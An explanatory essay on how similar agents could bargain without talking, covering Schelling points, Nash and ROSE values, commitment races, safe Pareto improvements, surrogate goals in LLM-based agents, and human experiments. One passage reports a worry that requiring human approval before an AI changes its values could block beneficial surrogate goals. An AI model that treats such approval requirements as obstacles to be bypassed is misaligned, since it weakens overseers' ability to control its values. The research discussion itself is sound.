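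The transfer game doesn't need a deadline to end like this, because Alice and Bob always choose separately after they talk. If the talks break down after only one amount has been mentioned, both will have that amount in mind when they choose. So a player who can make an offer and then cut off the conversation has an advantage. But if Alice thinks of this, her twin probably will too, and they may end up talking over each other.

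### Must rational players treat each other equally?

Nash's solution includes a symmetry condition, and the economist John Harsanyi defended such conditions as part of rationality. On this view, a rational bargainer won't expect a rational opponent to concede more than the bargainer would concede in the same position. Schelling separates the claim that rational players can recognise a common solution from the claim that the solution must be symmetric, which he thinks doesn't follow from their rationality.

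Suppose A and B can share $100 if they agree how to divide it, and they readily agree on $80 for A and $20 for B. It is hard to say what B did wrong. B expected A to hold out for $80, A expected B to accept $20, each knew what the other expected, and both were right. Perhaps a sign on the wall read "A $80, B $20" and each saw that the other would follow it. B would then have been mistaken to insist on $50. We can call B irrational only if we make equal treatment part of the definition of rationality.

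One could reply that such a case would never arise, because there are 9,999 ways to divide $100 to the nearest cent so that both people get something, and they are very unlikely to expect the same one by chance. Schelling agrees that they need a clue. Symmetry is an excellent clue, and it may be the only one in a game with nothing but numbers. But when there are others, we can learn which one people will use only by observing them.

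This matters for twins because the argument for symmetry sounds much like the argument for superrationality. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discuss a symmetric game with two good outcomes, each favouring a different player. They argue that whatever reason one player finds for choosing its favourite, the other will find a similar reason for choosing its own, so both will lose. Schelling answers that the players should look for something in their surroundings that distinguishes them, and the one it disfavours should accept the smaller share.

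Exact copies in exactly the same situation can't do this, since nothing distinguishes them. Alice and Bob can, because their different roles, which left them without a "same choice" to make, also give them clues that Hofstadter's players lacked. For instance, Alice's price is fixed and Bob's is not, so they might both expect him to name the amount. Or they might both expect her to name it, because she is the one who needs persuading. Schelling's argument shows that an unequal deal can be rational, but not that there will be a clue both players read the same way.

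### When the formula itself is salient

The Nash bargaining solution could also be a clue. Schelling imagines two players looking at a graph of all the pairs of payoffs they could get, and describes four games they might play with it:

- They bargain openly over which pair to choose.
- Each silently names a payoff, and they receive what they named if the pair is feasible.
- The rules are the same, but they get nothing unless the pair lies exactly on the boundary of the feasible set.
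- Any pair on the boundary wins them the same prizes, so they have no conflict of interest.

Schelling conjectures that players who find Nash's solution compelling in open bargaining would choose it in all four games. In the last game there is nothing to bargain over, so the solution can appeal to them only as a point that both can find. He suggests that this may be the real source of its appeal in the other games too.

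If so, the solution works only for players who know the formula and expect each other to use it. Schelling notes that R. B. Braithwaite proposed a different solution to the same kind of problem, and concludes that even mathematicians' tastes in mathematics may not be similar enough for them to coordinate.

Misyak and Chater allow that salience can also influence what people would agree on. If two people win a prize for naming the same make of car and Ford comes to mind first, Ford may be what they would "agree" on. The two accounts therefore overlap, since bargainers can use salience to choose among deals, and people looking for a salient deal can choose a bargaining formula. To tell the accounts apart, we have to see what makes the outcome change.

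### Testing the two accounts

In bargaining theory, the result depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point. If the outcome is a bargain, it should therefore change with outside options or threats, but not with labels, precedents or presentation alone. We should expect the reverse if it is a Schelling point.

Schelling tried a test of this kind on a small, informal sample. When people had to divide $100 with a partner by silently writing down claims, nearly all claimed $50. In another version, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to pay $25 in tax between them. Each wrote down a contribution, and if the contributions totaled less than $25, each had to pay the full $25. This is the same as dividing a $25 refund, but most people chose $10 for the poorer person and $15 for the richer one, in proportion to their incomes. When Schelling added details about family size and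 spending habits, most went back to an equal split.

Presentation explains the result better than bargaining theory does, even if incomes affect how much people value money. The poorer person would normally be more averse to risk, and the Nash solution would then make that person pay more than half the tax. The incomes were also the same in the version with extra details.

The transfer game is harder to interpret. With influences of 0.5, $2.25 maximises the product of the expected gains and $2.33 makes them equal. But $2.25 is also halfway between the least Alice would accept and the most Bob would send. This isn't a coincidence. If *s* is Alice's influence and *t* is Bob's, the product of their expected gains is

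(*s* × *x* − 1) × (5 × *t* − *x*),

which is zero at each end of the range and highest exactly in the middle. Two people who had never heard of Nash and simply split the difference would arrive at the same amount. If Alice and Bob settle on $2.25, we therefore learn almost nothing about which account is right. An agreement on $2.33 would be better evidence of a bargain, because few people would think of that number without working it out.

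We could change the outside options. The table shows what happens if somebody else offers Bob 20 cents to send nothing, or offers Alice 10 cents to keep her dollar.

| | Deals both would keep | Largest product | Equal expected gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside offers | $2 to $2.50 | $2.25 | $2.33 |
| Bob gets 20 cents if he sends nothing | $2 to $2.30 | $2.15 | $2.20 |
| Alice gets 10 cents if she keeps her dollar | $2.20 to $2.50 | $2.35 | $2.40 |

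Both players would still keep a $2.25 deal in every row. If they stay at $2.25 throughout, it is probably a Schelling point. If they follow the column for the largest product, the result is less clear, because "split the difference" gives the same numbers and can itself be the salient rule.

A cleaner test would change the presentation and leave the payoffs alone. We could tell the players that the previous pair settled on $2.40, or have Bob's payment form start at $2.10. No bargaining formula uses this information, so a shift towards $2.40 or $2.10 would be evidence of a Schelling point. But a precedent could also change the players' influences. If Alice hears that the last pair settled on $2.40, she may become more confident that Bob will keep that deal if and only if she does. An experimenter would therefore have to measure the influences again after each change.

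Threats provide another test. In the game where Dan could attack Carol, allowing threats moved the Nash solution from mutual cooperation to a lottery in which Dan defects 75% of the time. That lottery is harder to think of than mutual cooperation, so if pairs arrived at it, that would be strong evidence of bargaining. If they cooperated, they might have chosen a Schelling point, or they might be bargainers who ignore threats. Treutlein suspects that threats matter even less between agents who never communicate, since nobody makes one, but doesn't rule them out, because agents who imagine bargaining could also imagine threats.

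Each account could also explain part of the outcome. Costs, gains and influences determine which deals Alice and Bob would keep, and salience may determine which of those they choose. Salience would then matter most when the range of these deals is wide. Twins with perfect influence have $4 to disagree about, but twins with influences of 0.5 have only 50 cents.

### What is "no agreement" if nobody negotiates?

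A bargaining solution depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if negotiations fail, but players who never negotiate have no such outcome. We could define the disagreement point in several ways, and these give different results even in the transfer game.

The $2.25 figure comes from comparing keeping a deal with breaking it when the other player might still keep it. If we instead compare keeping the deal with neither player doing anything, the Nash solution is $3, as it was with a contract. The players wouldn't keep a $3 deal, and the closest they can get is just under $2.50. Making their gains as equal as possible gives the same answer. Both players could therefore accept the Nash formula, know each other's influence exactly, and still expect amounts that differ by almost 25 cents.

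The Schelling account avoids this problem, unless the salient rule happens to use a disagreement point.

### Groups that would do better on their own

In a standard bargaining problem, a single refusal ends the deal. Treutlein points out that when many agents cooperate, some of them can go ahead without the others. An outcome is in the core if no group of players could make all of its members better off by cooperating only with each other. With just Alice and Bob, this condition adds nothing new, since the only smaller groups are each of them alone. With three players, the condition can rule out the Nash bargaining solution.

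In one of Treutlein's examples, three players, whom we'll call Lena, Milo and Nina, each choose whom to help. The table shows what each act gives each player, in that order.

| | Help only oneself | Help Lena and Milo | Help all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lena** | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Milo** | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Nina** | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Not possible |

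If they all help only themselves, each gets 3. With this as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives Lena and Milo about 4.33 each and Nina about 5.67. But Lena and Milo can get 5 each by helping each other and ignoring Nina, so they have no reason to accept. Nina would gain the most from the three-way deal even though she can do very little for the others. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same flaw. The outcome in which Lena and Milo get 5 each and Nina gets 3 is stable.

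In a second example, every deal that improves on the Nash equilibrium for everyone is unstable. Lena and Milo each have a private project that is worth 5 to its owner and 5 to Nina. Each could instead work on a shared project, which gives Lena and Milo 4 each and Nina nothing, or on a compromise, which gives them 3 each and Nina 6. Nina can only provide 5 for herself.

| | Lena | Milo | Nina |
|---|---|---|---|
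| Private projects | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Shared project | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 17 |

The compromise is better for everyone than the private projects, but Lena and Milo both prefer the shared project and don't need Nina for it. As in Finnveden's game with Irene, Jack and Kate, two players can cooperate in a way that leaves the third worse off. If Nina won't accept less than 15, and Lena and Milo won't accept less than 8 each, no outcome satisfies all three. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. Nina can count on 15 only if the other two fail to notice that they could work together.

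Treutlein also proves that a stable outcome always exists if the players' contributions simply add up, as they do here, and if a group that leaves expects each outsider to do the least helpful thing that the outsider might do as part of some efficient deal. This assumption is pessimistic but excludes threats. It suggests a different disagreement point: what each player could get alone if everyone else responded in that way. In the second example, this lowers Nina's fallback from 15 to 5.

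Treutlein offers this disagreement point as one that guarantees stability, but it guarantees only that some stable outcome will be at least as good for everyone as the disagreement point itself. The Nash solution may not be one of the stable outcomes. In the second example, the Nash solution now gives Lena and Milo 7 each and Nina 11, but those two can still get 8 each on their own. In the first example, the new disagreement point is the same as the old one, so nothing changes. A disagreement point that was already stable would solve the problem, as Treutlein notes, but then no deal could make everyone better off, and there would be little left to bargain over.

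On the Schelling account, a group also has to be obvious to its members. Ten players could form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, but only one group includes everybody. When Schelling gave people a map with many houses and a single crossroads, they went to the crossroads. Similarly, a deal among all ten players might survive even if some smaller group would do better alone, because its members wouldn't know which group to form. A group whose members have something conspicuous in common, such as the same values, would find it much easier to leave.

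## What if each side has a different idea of a fair deal?

Suppose Alice and Bob again have an escrow agent who will enforce any deal they both sign. Both want a deal, and neither wants to cheat. But Alice thinks *x* = $3 is fair because it gives them $2 each, while Bob thinks *x* = $2 is fair because it doubles Alice's dollar. If both insist, they get nothing.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the agents agree on an outcome to aim for and only need a way to reach it, which programs like FairBot provide. In a bargaining problem, the agents want different Pareto-optimal outcomes. As agents become more capable, they will probably get better at solving collective action problems. It's less obvious that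 they will get better at bargaining, because the obstacle is another agent that may be becoming more capable too.

### Accepting some unfair offers

Suppose Bob makes a final offer of $2. If Alice had a policy of accepting anything above $1, he would offer her $1.01 instead. She could prevent this by refusing everything below $3, but then she would get nothing if Bob honestly disagrees with her about what is fair.

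*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes that an agent should accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal the agent considers fair. In Yudkowsky's example, two programs play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The first program thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks it should get 13 and the first 11. They could settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Each then gets less than its opponent considers fair, so neither gains by exaggerating its claims, and both still do better than 8.

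A later version of the rule uses chance. When Bob offers less than Alice thinks is fair, she accepts with a probability just low enough that he would have done better to make the fair offer. If he offers $2, he gains $3 when she accepts, compared with $2 from the fair offer of $3, so she accepts with a probability just under two thirds. His expected gain is then slightly less than $2. Hers is about 67 cents, which is less than the $1 she would get by always accepting but more than she would get by always refusing. In general, she accepts an offer of *x* below $3 with a probability just under 2/(5 − *x*), which is 95% for an offer of $2.90 and 57% for $1.50.

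If Bob knows this and only cares about money, he offers $3 and they lose nothing. But if both are sincere and Bob keeps offering $2 on principle, they fail to agree a third of the time and lose $1.33 on average. They lose even more if Alice makes the final offer and asks for $3. Bob thinks she should gain $1, but her proposal would give her $2, so he accepts just under half the time.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Stuart Armstrong suggests a less wasteful method, which gives each player the amount the other considers fair for them. Alice would gain $1 and Bob $2. The escrow agent could arrange this by taking $3 from Bob, giving Alice $2 and destroying the remaining dollar.

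| | Alice's average gain | Bob's average gain | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob offers $2 and Alice applies the rule | $0.67 | $2 | $1.33 |
| Alice asks for $3 and Bob applies the rule | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Each sets the other's gain | $1 | $2 | $1 |

Another commenter objects that Armstrong's method gives neither player a reason to be generous. Alice's gain depends only on what Bob thinks is fair, so she could cut his share, or threaten to, without losing anything herself. Under Yudkowsky's original proposal, a player who claims more also ends up with less. The commenter thinks a tiny penalty would be enough if the players could read each other's programs perfectly, and the two methods would then give almost the same result.

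Alice also has to know what Bob stands to gain. Suppose her dollar is worth $8 to him, so that an equal split would give each of them a gain of $3.50. If he claims it is worth only $5 and she believes him, she accepts an offer of $2 two thirds of the time. His expected gain is then $4, so he does better by lying. She also has to know whether he can make the offer to anyone else. If the dollar really is worth $5 to him, but he can make the same offer to a second Alice whenever the first refuses, each has to accept no more than about 42% of the time to keep his expected gain at $2.

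A CDT agent could refuse Bob's final offer only if she had bound herself in advance, but a UDT agent could follow the rule without doing so.

### Making threats count for less

The rule doesn't tell Alice which deal is fair. One candidate is the coco value, but it requires that gaining a new option never lower a player's value, so it rewards Bob for finding ways to hurt her. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* rejects that requirement, using the game of Chicken as a counterexample.

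Two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. If one car was built without a steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. If that car had a steering wheel, the opponent could reasonably expect its driver to swerve some of the time, so the extra option makes that driver worse off.

Diffractor suggests using a correlated equilibrium as the disagreement point and splitting any further gains equally. Neither player would then want to depart from their part of the fallback if talks failed. Suppose Bob can again spend $1 to destroy $5 worth of Alice's property. He would never want to do this, so the fallback is that nobody does anything, and *x* is $3, compared with $1 under Nash's threats.

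One problem with this approach is that many games have several correlated equilibria, and the players may disagree about which to fall back on. In Chicken, each driver would choose the one where the other swerves. It is also unclear how to define the fallback for a group when there are more than two players. A commenter makes the more basic objection that updateless agents don't dismiss a threat on the grounds that the other side wouldn't want to carry it out. An updateless agent might carry out the threat because a policy of doing so looked best in advance.

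### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, doesn't require choosing an equilibrium. It assumes that a coin toss decides which player commits to an act first. To get the other player's help, the first player has to leave them at least what they could get by responding selfishly to that act. The first player's extractable surplus for any act is therefore the highest total the two could reach if the other player responded helpfully, minus that amount.

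Let *M* be the highest possible total in the whole game, and let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be the most that each player can extract by going first. The ROSE value gives the first player

*M*/2 + (*E*₁ − *E*₂)/2,

and the other player gets the rest of *M*. We can compute this for the hot-dog vendors Dora and Ed, who make $240 in total if she sells at the beach and he sells at the airport:

1. If Dora commits to the beach, Ed could make $50 by joining her there. She has to leave him that much to send him to the airport, so she can extract $190. Committing to the airport would be worse for her.
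2. If Ed commits to the beach, Dora could make $100 by joining him. They would make $180 in total if she went to the airport instead, so he can extract $80. He could extract only $40 by committing to the airport.
3. Dora's ROSE value is therefore $120 + ($190 − $80)/2 = $175, and Ed's is $65.

Dora makes $200 at the beach, so she pays Ed $25. Under the coco value, she paid him $55.

Now suppose Ed can smash Dora's stall for free, which would cost her $100 wherever she sells. The coco payment rises from $55 to $105. The ROSE payment stays at $25. Smashing the stall would reduce the total and Dora's selfish payoff by the same amount, so Ed can't extract any more.

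The ROSE value is less resistant to conditional threats. Suppose Ed can smash the stall only if Dora joins him at the beach. Her best selfish reply is now to go to the airport and make $80, so Ed can extract $100 instead of $80. The ROSE payment rises by $10, so Ed still gains from the threat, but much less than under the coco value, where the payment would rise by $35.

In the transfer game, the ROSE value gives Bob the whole $4 gain. Alice can't extract any of it by going first. If she pays, Bob has his $5 and no selfish reason to send her anything, and if she keeps her dollar, they have nothing to share. Bob can extract all of it by committing to send nothing and then offering her just enough to cover her dollar. The formula gives Alice $2 + ($0 − $4)/2 = $0, so *x* is $1.

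This seems harsh on Alice. The ROSE value lets her commit to an act but not to a conditional policy such as "I will pay only if you send me $3". Diffractor excludes such policies because allowing them would also allow threats such as "I will hurt you unless you give in". But refusing to work for free doesn't seem like a threat in the same sense. Similarly, if a baker has already baked bread and has no other use for it, the ROSE value gives the baker almost nothing for it. If the baker and the buyer make the deal before baking, the price has to at least cover the ingredients.

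The calculation also assumes that the players can pay each other in a currency they value equally, that each is equally likely to go first, and that the second player responds selfishly unless paid to do otherwise. Diffractor has a proof that the ROSE value is the only rule satisfying a few natural conditions, but the proof covers only games where one player acts and the other can do nothing but pay. Without such payments, a game can have several ROSE solutions, and the players would also have to bargain over which one to use.

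So if Alice favours an equal split and Bob favours the ROSE value, they could both be using impartial rules and still disagree by $2. If Bob offered Alice $1.01 and she applied Yudkowsky's rule, she would refuse about half the time.

### The commitment race

Each player might also try to settle the disagreement by committing first. If Bob irrevocably instructs his lawyer to sign nothing above $2, Alice does better to accept $2 than to get nothing. She could do the same to him by committing to sign nothing below $4. Suppose they agree on $3 if neither commits. The table lists Alice's gain first.

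| | Bob stays flexible | Bob locks in $2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays flexible** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Alice locks in $4** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. If Alice thinks Bob will lock in his demand with probability *l*, and that her choice is no evidence about his, locking in $4 is worth 3 × (1 − *l*) and staying flexible is worth 2 − *l*. She does better to lock in if *l* is below one half. If each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will lock in, both do so and get nothing. They could both regret this afterwards, even though each did what looked best at the time.

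Committing only works if the other side finds out in time. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each is slow to verify what the other has done, both may bind their successors before learning that their demands are incompatible. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a related problem in which one player claims resources and the other sees the claim only imperfectly. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both know each other's preferences, and it becomes more likely as observations get less accurate.

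The race can also discourage the players from thinking about each other. If Alice works out that Bob is likely to lock in $2, her best response is to give in. If Bob expects her to work this out, he has more reason to lock it in. Alice might therefore prefer to commit before she has thought much about Bob.

### Do updateless agents escape the race?

Some people argue that updateless agents don't need to race to commit first. At any time, such an agent can do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to, so it loses nothing by thinking first. Bob also gains nothing by committing early against an Alice who follows Yudkowsky's rule. She treats a locked-in offer of $2 like any other offer of $2 and accepts it just under two thirds of the time, so Bob gets less on average than if he had offered $3.

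DiGiovanni agrees that updatelessness could prevent some foolish commitments, such as those an agent makes because it overlooked an obvious compromise. But if Alice and Bob both refuse to let their demands depend on what they learn about each other's demands, they again face the game of Chicken above. Each will commit to a demand if they initially believe the other will probably give in, and their initial beliefs may not be compatible. Alice can't avoid this by learning everything about Bob and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would depend on what she had learned, and Bob could exploit that.

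Yudkowsky's rule has a similar weakness if Bob must commit before he knows Alice's policy. In the comments on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, one reader argues that nobody would rationally threaten an agent who follows the rule. The agenda's author replies that Bob may have committed because he expected Alice to follow a different policy. Suppose he thinks there is a 25% chance that she accepts anything above $1 and a 75% chance that she follows the rule. Committing to offer her $2 then earns him about $2.25 on average, more than the $2 he would get by offering $3.

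Alice could deter this Bob by accepting an offer of $2 only 55% of the time. Yudkowsky makes the same general point in a comment on the original essay, where he says the penalty for unfair offers has to be steep enough to outweigh the chance of meeting someone who gives in. But a steeper penalty also means that Alice and Bob lose more on average when they honestly disagree about what is fair. And if Bob thinks Alice is more than two-thirds likely to give in, he will offer $2 even if she would otherwise refuse every time.

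Close twins have more reason to stay flexible, because locking in a demand is evidence that the other has done the same. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob locks in his demand if she stays flexible. Staying flexible is then worth $1.90 to her on average, and she prefers it if she thinks the chance would be above about 37% if she locked in her own demand. DiGiovanni doubts that the two decisions are usually linked strongly enough, partly because agents that share a decision theory may have learned to bargain by dealing with different partners. An agent that expects the other to give in also has a reason to make its own decision less similar to the other's.

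DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Fair demands are safer than aggressive ones because more agents will accept them. The disagreement is over whether we can be confident that agents will avoid such conflict when they have unfamiliar values and may have to commit before thinking carefully.

### Making failure less costly

Alice and Bob could also try to reduce the harm from failing to reach a deal, without first agreeing on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that never leaves any of them worse off than their original strategies would have, and sometimes leaves at least one better off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalized the idea in 2022. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who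 would otherwise fight over territory, but could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting it as the war would have. The lottery avoids the destruction of war, but the parties have to agree on the odds, and each may suspect the other of exaggerating its strength.

Another example is a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017. Suppose Alice sends an AI agent to negotiate with Bob, who can spend $1 to destroy $5 worth of her property. She makes the agent care as much about preventing Bob from burning one of his own dollars as about preventing him from destroying her property. Bob can now threaten to burn a dollar instead, which costs him the same and puts the same pressure on her agent. If the talks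 fail and he carries out the threat, Alice loses nothing.

A surrogate goal protects Alice only when her agent refuses to give in. It doesn't get her a better deal, since the agent gives in as often as before. The goal also has to be credible, because Bob will go back to threatening her property if he thinks the agent doesn't care about the burned dollar. If both threats are equally easy for him to carry out and work equally well, he may threaten her property anyway. Alice could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but that would put her in more danger if Bob doesn't understand the arrangement.

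*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to give language models a surrogate goal of this kind, tested on 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning the model worked much better than just explaining the goal in a prompt. Another method worked about as well as fine-tuning and had fewer side effects. It has a model translate the surrogate threat into the ordinary one, then asks for a response in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

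### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues study players who submit programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two assistants are scheduling a meeting for their players. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first player and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both players get nothing. Each assistant might insist on its own player's favourite slot because it expects the other to give in.

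The players can add a renegotiation step to their programs:

1. Each program works out what would happen if both made their original demands.
2. If that outcome is inefficient, each program lists the improvements it would accept. The list can depend on the other program's code.
3. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Otherwise, the original demands stand.

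If the assistants clash over slots 1 and 2, they could renegotiate to slot 3. The players could disagree again about which improvement to accept, but DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each is willing to renegotiate at least to a minimum level. At that level, each gets what it would receive in its least favourite Pareto-optimal outcome, which is 1 point each in this game.

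To see why, suppose the first player adds outcomes to its list that raise the second player's payoff to that minimum but no higher. The second player has no reason to bargain harder in response, because the additions never give it more than its worst efficient outcome would. The first player can also limit the additions to opponents who would otherwise leave it with something worse, so it keeps its chance of slot 1. If it offered more than the minimum, the second player might stop accepting slot 1 in the hope of getting the better offer.

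The proof assumes the players are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate or for adding these outcomes. They must also be able to verify each other's programs and have a common rule for choosing from the overlap. Agreeing on this rule is easier than agreeing on a division, because they could get the same outcomes under any rule by adjusting their lists.

In the transfer game, if every deal from $1 to $5 is available, this guarantee gives neither player more than they would get from no deal, because each player's least favourite deal gives them no gain. If Bob could send only amounts between $2 and $4, it would guarantee them $1 each. Renegotiation would also help if Bob were about to carry out his threat, which would leave Alice with −$5 and him with −$1. Both would then be better off going back to no deal, even if they never agreed on a fair value of *x*.

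### Why someone might refuse a safe improvement

A player may still refuse to take part because making failure less harmful can make the other side bolder. DiGiovanni raises this problem for a procedure Yudkowsky suggested, in which both sides gradually concede towards a wasteful compromise. Suppose one AI expects its opponent to back down for fear of a fight. If the AI agrees to the procedure, its opponent has less to fear and may demand more, so the AI stays out. The opponent could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

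The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes two conditions that might remove this worry. The first is that an agent's demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part. The second is that they also don't depend on whether the agent expects the other side to take part. The second is harder to meet, because an agent that foresees a safe improvement might raise its demands long before the negotiation starts. Nobody has settled which condition a cautious counterpart would insist on. If it is the second, Alice should give her agent the surrogate goal before anyone fixes its demands, so that an agent that cares about the threat decides how hard to bargain.

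Even when a safe improvement exists, the players may have trouble finding it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. It gives efficient ways to check for such improvements in some settings, but shows that the problem is computationally hard in others.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that earlier decisions could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If the AI then couldn't reach anyone to approve the change because of a conflict, it couldn't adopt a surrogate goal even if both sides would benefit.

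## What do people and language models do?

Alice and Bob have so far been idealised agents. Experiments can show whether unequal payoffs make it harder for real people to cooperate, and whether people choose the deals given by bargaining formulas or the ones that stand out. But they can't show which decision theory people follow, because someone who cooperates may expect a similar person to choose the same way, but may also be kind or hope for a favour in return.

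### Prisoner's dilemmas with unequal payoffs

In *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007) had 54 students at the University of Bonn play a prisoner's dilemma 40 times with the same partner. Nine pairs played for high payoffs, nine for low payoffs, and nine with one player on each scale. The low payoffs were two thirds of the high ones, and on either scale a player who cooperated while the other defected got nothing.

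| | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector gets | Cooperation rate | Pairs with over 20 rounds of mutual cooperation in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High payoffs** | 12, 12 | 6, 6 | 18 | 59% | 4 of 9 |
| **Low payoffs** | 8, 8 | 4, 4 | 12 | 70% | 7 of 9 |
| **Unequal payoffs** | 12, 8 | 6, 4 | 18 or 12 | 39% | 1 of 9 |

The unequal pairs cooperated significantly less than the equal pairs combined, but the difference between the unequal pairs and the high-payoff equal pairs alone could be due to chance.

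The Nash bargaining solution doesn't predict this drop. Multiplying one player's payoffs by two thirds doesn't change which act is best for that player or how closely linked twins would have to be to cooperate. The Nash solution is still for both to cooperate every time. So the players probably compared their payoffs with their partners', or expected their partners to do so.

Players who want equality have other ways to cooperate. If the better-paid player always cooperates and the other defects every fourth round, both average 9 points. If the other defects every eighth round instead, both gain equally over mutual defection. None of the nine pairs found either pattern. One pair took turns defecting for the last 20 rounds, which earned them 9 and 6 points on average, less than the 12 and 8 they would have got by cooperating.

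This looks like a missing Schelling point, because the obvious way to cooperate was unequal and the equal ways were hard to find without talking. But partners who meet 40 times have a causal reason to cooperate, so we can't learn much about twins from these results.

An experiment by Croson (1999), which Beckenkamp and colleagues review, is closer to a one-shot game because its 80 participants played against strangers. Croson created the inequality by adding 10 points to each of one player's payoffs and subtracting 10 from each of the other's. Cooperation fell from 77.5% to 62.5%. The guard-inmate game has the same kind of inequality, which shouldn't matter to players who care only about their own points.

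Other experiments suggest that people do compare payoffs. Talley (1974) found that telling players each other's payoffs increased cooperation when the payoffs were equal and reduced it when they were unequal. When Sheposh and Gallo (1973) tripled one player's payoffs, the worse-paid players cooperated 25% of the time and the better-paid ones 37%. Sheposh and Gallo suspected that the worse-paid players were defecting to narrow the gap, even if that meant earning less themselves.

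People can find more complicated deals, especially if they can talk. Murnighan and colleagues ran a series of unequal games around 1990 in which players could exchange messages. Players often settled on a pattern where the worse-paid player defected regularly and the other tolerated it. They rarely cooperated when they couldn't communicate. In a similar game without messages, one pair in Lave (1965) cooperated for five rounds and let the worse-paid player defect alone in the sixth, which gave them equal earnings. Most of the other pairs struggled to understand each other's signals. Compensating the worse-paid player looks more like a bargain than a Schelling point, since few people would immediately think of a six-round cycle. But in many of these games, taking turns could earn at least one player more than steady cooperation, so they weren't strictly repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

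### Deals that bind once confirmed

People cooperate much more when they can bind each other. Attanasi and colleagues tested their procedure, in which a pair of proposed acts binds both players once the proposer confirms it, with 216 students in Spain and Italy. Of the 54 pairs in which the power to confirm alternated between the players, 91% agreed to cooperate, as did 93% of the 54 pairs in which one player always had this power.

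More surprisingly, only two pairs in each group signed a contract in which the proposer defected and the other player cooperated. A player who alone can confirm might hold out for such a contract, which pays that player 25 and the other 5 and is one of the equilibria. All four players who got 5 said afterwards that they had accepted by mistake.

Whether the power to confirm was fixed or alternated did affect how long pairs took to agree. When one player held it throughout, 31% of pairs agreed to cooperate in the first round, compared with 11% when it alternated. Proposers opened by offering to cooperate in 20 pairs with fixed power and 19 with alternating power, but 18 of the 20 got a cooperative reply at once, compared with only 6 of the 19. Attanasi and colleagues think that when the power alternated, the responders wanted a turn at being in charge. But fixed power also led to some very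 long negotiations, so pairs with fixed power took 9 rounds on average to agree to cooperate, compared with 3.5 for pairs with alternating power.

Bargaining power therefore seems to have affected the timing more than the terms. This is only weak evidence against the bargaining account, because mutual cooperation was the only contract that both players preferred to mutual defection. It was also equal and easy to spot, so both accounts predict it. Confirmed contracts were binding, so the experiment didn't test whether people would keep an unenforced deal.

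### The game with traps

Virtual bargaining is the theory that people do what they would agree to if they could talk. Misyak and Chater tested it on 18 students at the University of Warwick, using a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator can spend 1 point on a trap that leaves a defector with −100. Each student faced a randomly chosen partner in every game. In some games, only one player or neither player could set a trap.

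| The player's options | Cooperated | Defected | Set a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate or defect, with no traps in the game | 7.5% | 92.5% | – |
| Cooperate or defect, when the other player can set a trap | 86.1% | 13.9% | – |
| Cooperate or set a trap, when the other player can defect | 67.5% | – | 32.5% |
| All three, for both players | 69.4% | 8.9% | 21.7% |

Nash equilibrium predicts no traps, and virtual bargaining predicts them just over 7% of the time. The students set traps at least three times that often, and defection almost disappeared. In the full game, no pair ended up at mutual defection.

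These results fit virtual bargaining better than Nash equilibrium, but some students may have set traps because they enjoyed punishing defectors, and others may have set them by mistake. Misyak and Chater suggest a test with a weaker trap that leaves a defector with 25 points instead of −100. Players would then need to set the trap more than two thirds of the time to deter defection. If traps were just mistakes, players should never set them more often than they simply cooperate, because simply cooperating always earns one point more.

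The small group is another problem. Half the students always chose rows of the payoff table and half always chose columns, so each had only nine possible partners and met each of them about ten times over 90 games. Setting a trap could therefore discourage people from defecting in later games. Defection fell from 23% to 7% between the first and second halves of the games where only one player could set traps. But defection was already below 25% the first time students played those games, so learning can't explain the whole effect.

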